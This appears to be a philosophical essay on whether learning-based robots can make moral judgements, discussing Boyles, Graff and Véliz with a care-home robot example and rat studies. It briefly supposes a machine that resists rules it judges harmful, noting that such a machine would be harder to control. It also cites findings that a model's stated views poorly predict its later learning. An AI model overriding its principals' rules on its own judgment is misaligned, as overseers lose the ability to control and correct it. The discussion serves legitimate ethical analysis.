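David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals tend to slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no "ought" follows from facts alone. *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?* (Boyles, 2024) applies this to machines. A bottom-up machine gets its moral ideas by collecting data from its surroundings. Those data are all facts, so the machine's apparent moral judgements have no proper basis.

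In the care home, the robot might record that residents flinched in 30 of 100 close passes. It follows that the robot ought to keep its distance only if we add the premise that frightening people is bad, which the engineer supplied when she made a flinch count as −5. Boyles would ask what justifies her choice, given that philosophers still disagree about which moral theory is correct.

This argument seems to apply to children as well, which counts against it. A child also learns from facts she observes. When she hits her brother, she notices that he cries and that her father frowns. If learning from facts left a machine's judgements without a basis, it should leave hers without one too. Boyles reports the comparison between educating such machines and bringing up children but doesn't consider how it affects the argument.

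A critic could answer that the child brings something of her own, such as a natural concern for her brother. Hume thought morality rested on feelings of this kind. But then the objection becomes that the robot lacks the right starting concern, rather than that it learned from facts. A designer can give a machine a starting concern too, as Yoshida and Man did when they made a partner's needs part of an agent's own. The critic would have to explain why that doesn't count, and the argument from feeling is probably the best way to do so.

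The argument also confuses how someone came to hold a belief with whether the belief is justified. Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises. A woman may have learned from her grandmother that cruelty is wrong and still be able to defend that belief on other grounds. Boyles has made the same argument against top-down machines and autonomous weapons, so it gives an engineer no reason to prefer written rules to learning.

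A robot still cannot determine from any amount of data whether the people it learns from are right. Boyles draws on Seth Baum, who points out that before a machine can learn a society's ethics, someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A robot that learns from complaints, for example, in effect counts only the views of residents who complain.

Research on rats shows how experience can be a poor guide to whom to help. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) found that rats would free a trapped stranger of their own strain, but would free one of another strain only if they had lived with at least one rat of that strain. Their experience determined which strangers they helped, although nothing in it showed that strain ought to matter.

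Children do somewhat better. Railton cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds in several cultures resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, so they aren't just absorbing whatever people around them accept. A machine that could do this would be safer when given harmful rules, but it would also be harder to control.

Boyles's argument is about what justifies a judgement, so it affects how much credit a machine deserves for its judgements, but it doesn't show that the machine is dangerous. A robot can keep a safe distance from everyone for years without solving Hume's is-ought problem, as most people do. A robot that copies bad customs is a safety problem, but engineers can recognise and correct the copying without settling where values come from.

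### Learning from examples without a shared life

Graff's own argument against learning machines comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined a pupil learning to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Nothing in the earlier numbers rules this out. Graff extends the point to morals:

1. Any finite set of moral examples fits indefinitely many ways of going on.
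2. People mostly go on in the same way because they share a "form of life", which includes their natural reactions and their upbringing.
3. A machine trained on labelled examples shares neither.
4. Its past record is therefore the only evidence that it will go on as we would, and a record is open to the same doubt as the pupil's first 500 numbers.
5. So we can't establish in advance that such a machine is morally competent.

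Graff accepts that a machine might be competent, doing as well as a good person or better, and argues only that we couldn't know this beforehand.

In one of his examples, which would also fit the care home, a robot has learned to step in when a forgetful patient on a strict gluten-free diet orders bread. A person would understand that the point is to protect the patient from gluten. The robot may have learned only to react to things shaped like bread, in which case it would also stop him from buying gluten-free bread when that comes on the market.

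A person who made this mistake would be easy to correct. Someone could explain the mistake, perhaps with a familiar comparison, and tell from her answer and tone of voice whether she had understood. With a neural network, Graff writes, we can only add more examples and retrain it, and it can't confirm that it has grasped their point.

This part of the argument soon became dated, because people now explain mistakes to language models in ordinary words and ask them to imagine how someone else would feel, and the models often give good answers. But these answers are weaker evidence than they would be from a person. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the views a model expressed poorly predicted what it learned from later training. Graff could reply that we trust people's explanations partly because we know so much about how their words relate to their actions.

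Another way to gather evidence is to vary the situation, as researchers did with rats because nobody can ask a rat for its reasons. They tried a toy, an empty box, a free companion, a separate exit and a drug, and each result ruled out a possible explanation. Engineers can run far more variations on a robot than on a rat, restore it to exactly the same state between trials and often examine what changes inside it. The fact that the rat researchers still disagree after 15 years therefore supports Graff less than it might seem to.

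Another reply is to restrict the machine's job. Graff himself suggests that machines could make moral decisions where we can list nearly everything relevant and state exactly how it counts. This is more likely in public decisions, where personal relationships shouldn't matter and we don't want officials to use discretion. He offers disaster triage as a candidate, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees to divide scarce medical help among casualties.

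A public setting alone isn't enough. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly because of innocent mistakes on their forms. Investigators partly blamed officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to look at individual cases.

By these standards a care home is a poor place for a moral machine, because much depends on who a resident is, what the staff know about her and what somebody promised her last week. Some of the robot's work is more suitable, such as taking laundry along a service corridor at night. Graff recommends rules or a hybrid for restricted jobs and remains doubtful about systems that only learn. That seems a little too strict, because a narrow job also limits how many unexpected situations a learned system will face, which makes its record more informative.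 He allows that self-driving cars might be worth having even if they sometimes make wrong moral decisions, provided they save many lives, so a good enough record can outweigh the doubt about systems that only learn.

Of the four arguments, this one bears most directly on safety, because it concerns whether people can rely on robots' future conduct. It matters just as much to someone with no interest in whether robots deserve praise.

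### Understanding pain without feeling it

In philosophy of mind, a "zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are the moral equivalent. She holds that a moral agent has to understand what it means to hurt someone, which requires knowing what pain feels like. She concludes that algorithms, which feel nothing, don't understand what they do to people and can't be responsible for it. A value in such a system is only an entry on a list with a number attached, like the care-home robot's −5.

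Wallach and colleagues discuss a related argument by Steve Torrance. He thought that moral agency requires a kind of reasoning that depends on empathy, and that probably only living organisms can have the necessary feelings.

Wallach and colleagues take his view seriously but reply that an agent can respond well to some moral challenges without empathy. They count any choice as moral if concern for its effects on others influences it. That includes many small decisions, such as whether to wait in a corridor, and functional morality is enough for those. Newen and colleagues give the human example of an anaesthetist who sees that a patient is frightened of the injection and calms him without feeling fear herself.

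Railton thinks an artificial system could work out people's inner states from their behaviour and give weight to their goals without reliving their experiences. In the same way, a program might translate a French line as "the snows of yesteryear" rather than the clumsy "snows of previous years" without feeling any nostalgia. He also points out that governments and companies have no feelings of their own, yet they make and keep commitments, and people have found ways to hold them to account.

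Véliz could say, though, that the anaesthetist understands fear from experience, having been frightened before. The translation example shows only that a system can produce the right words. These replies do support the claim that a system without feelings can behave acceptably and have a good deal of moral sensitivity. They don't show that it understands suffering in Véliz's sense, but functional morality was never meant to show this.

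Feeling may also affect conduct in practice. The drugged rats left their companions in the restrainer, which suggests that a rat's own distress partly motivates it to help. A robot needs something else to motivate it, and that substitute can fail in its own ways. The metal-cased robot that judged bumps by its own experience would have been dangerous to a woman with brittle bones. But an engineer can correct that error by giving the robot better information about bones, without making it feel anything.

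The rat also shows that feeling isn't enough for moral agency. It almost certainly feels pain and fear, which no one has shown for the robot, yet we don't hold the rat responsible for anything. Véliz's argument is therefore best read as giving one of several conditions for praise and blame. If she is right, the robot can't deserve either, but that doesn't make its next trip down the corridor any more dangerous.

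Her conclusion does affect what happens after an accident. When a porter knocks somebody over, blame can make him sorry and more careful, and the injured person may want an apology from him. Arkin's guilt score could take away a robot's permission to overtake, but it couldn't make the robot sorry. The resident's family would have to question the engineer who set the penalty for frightening someone and the manager who let the robot into the corridor.
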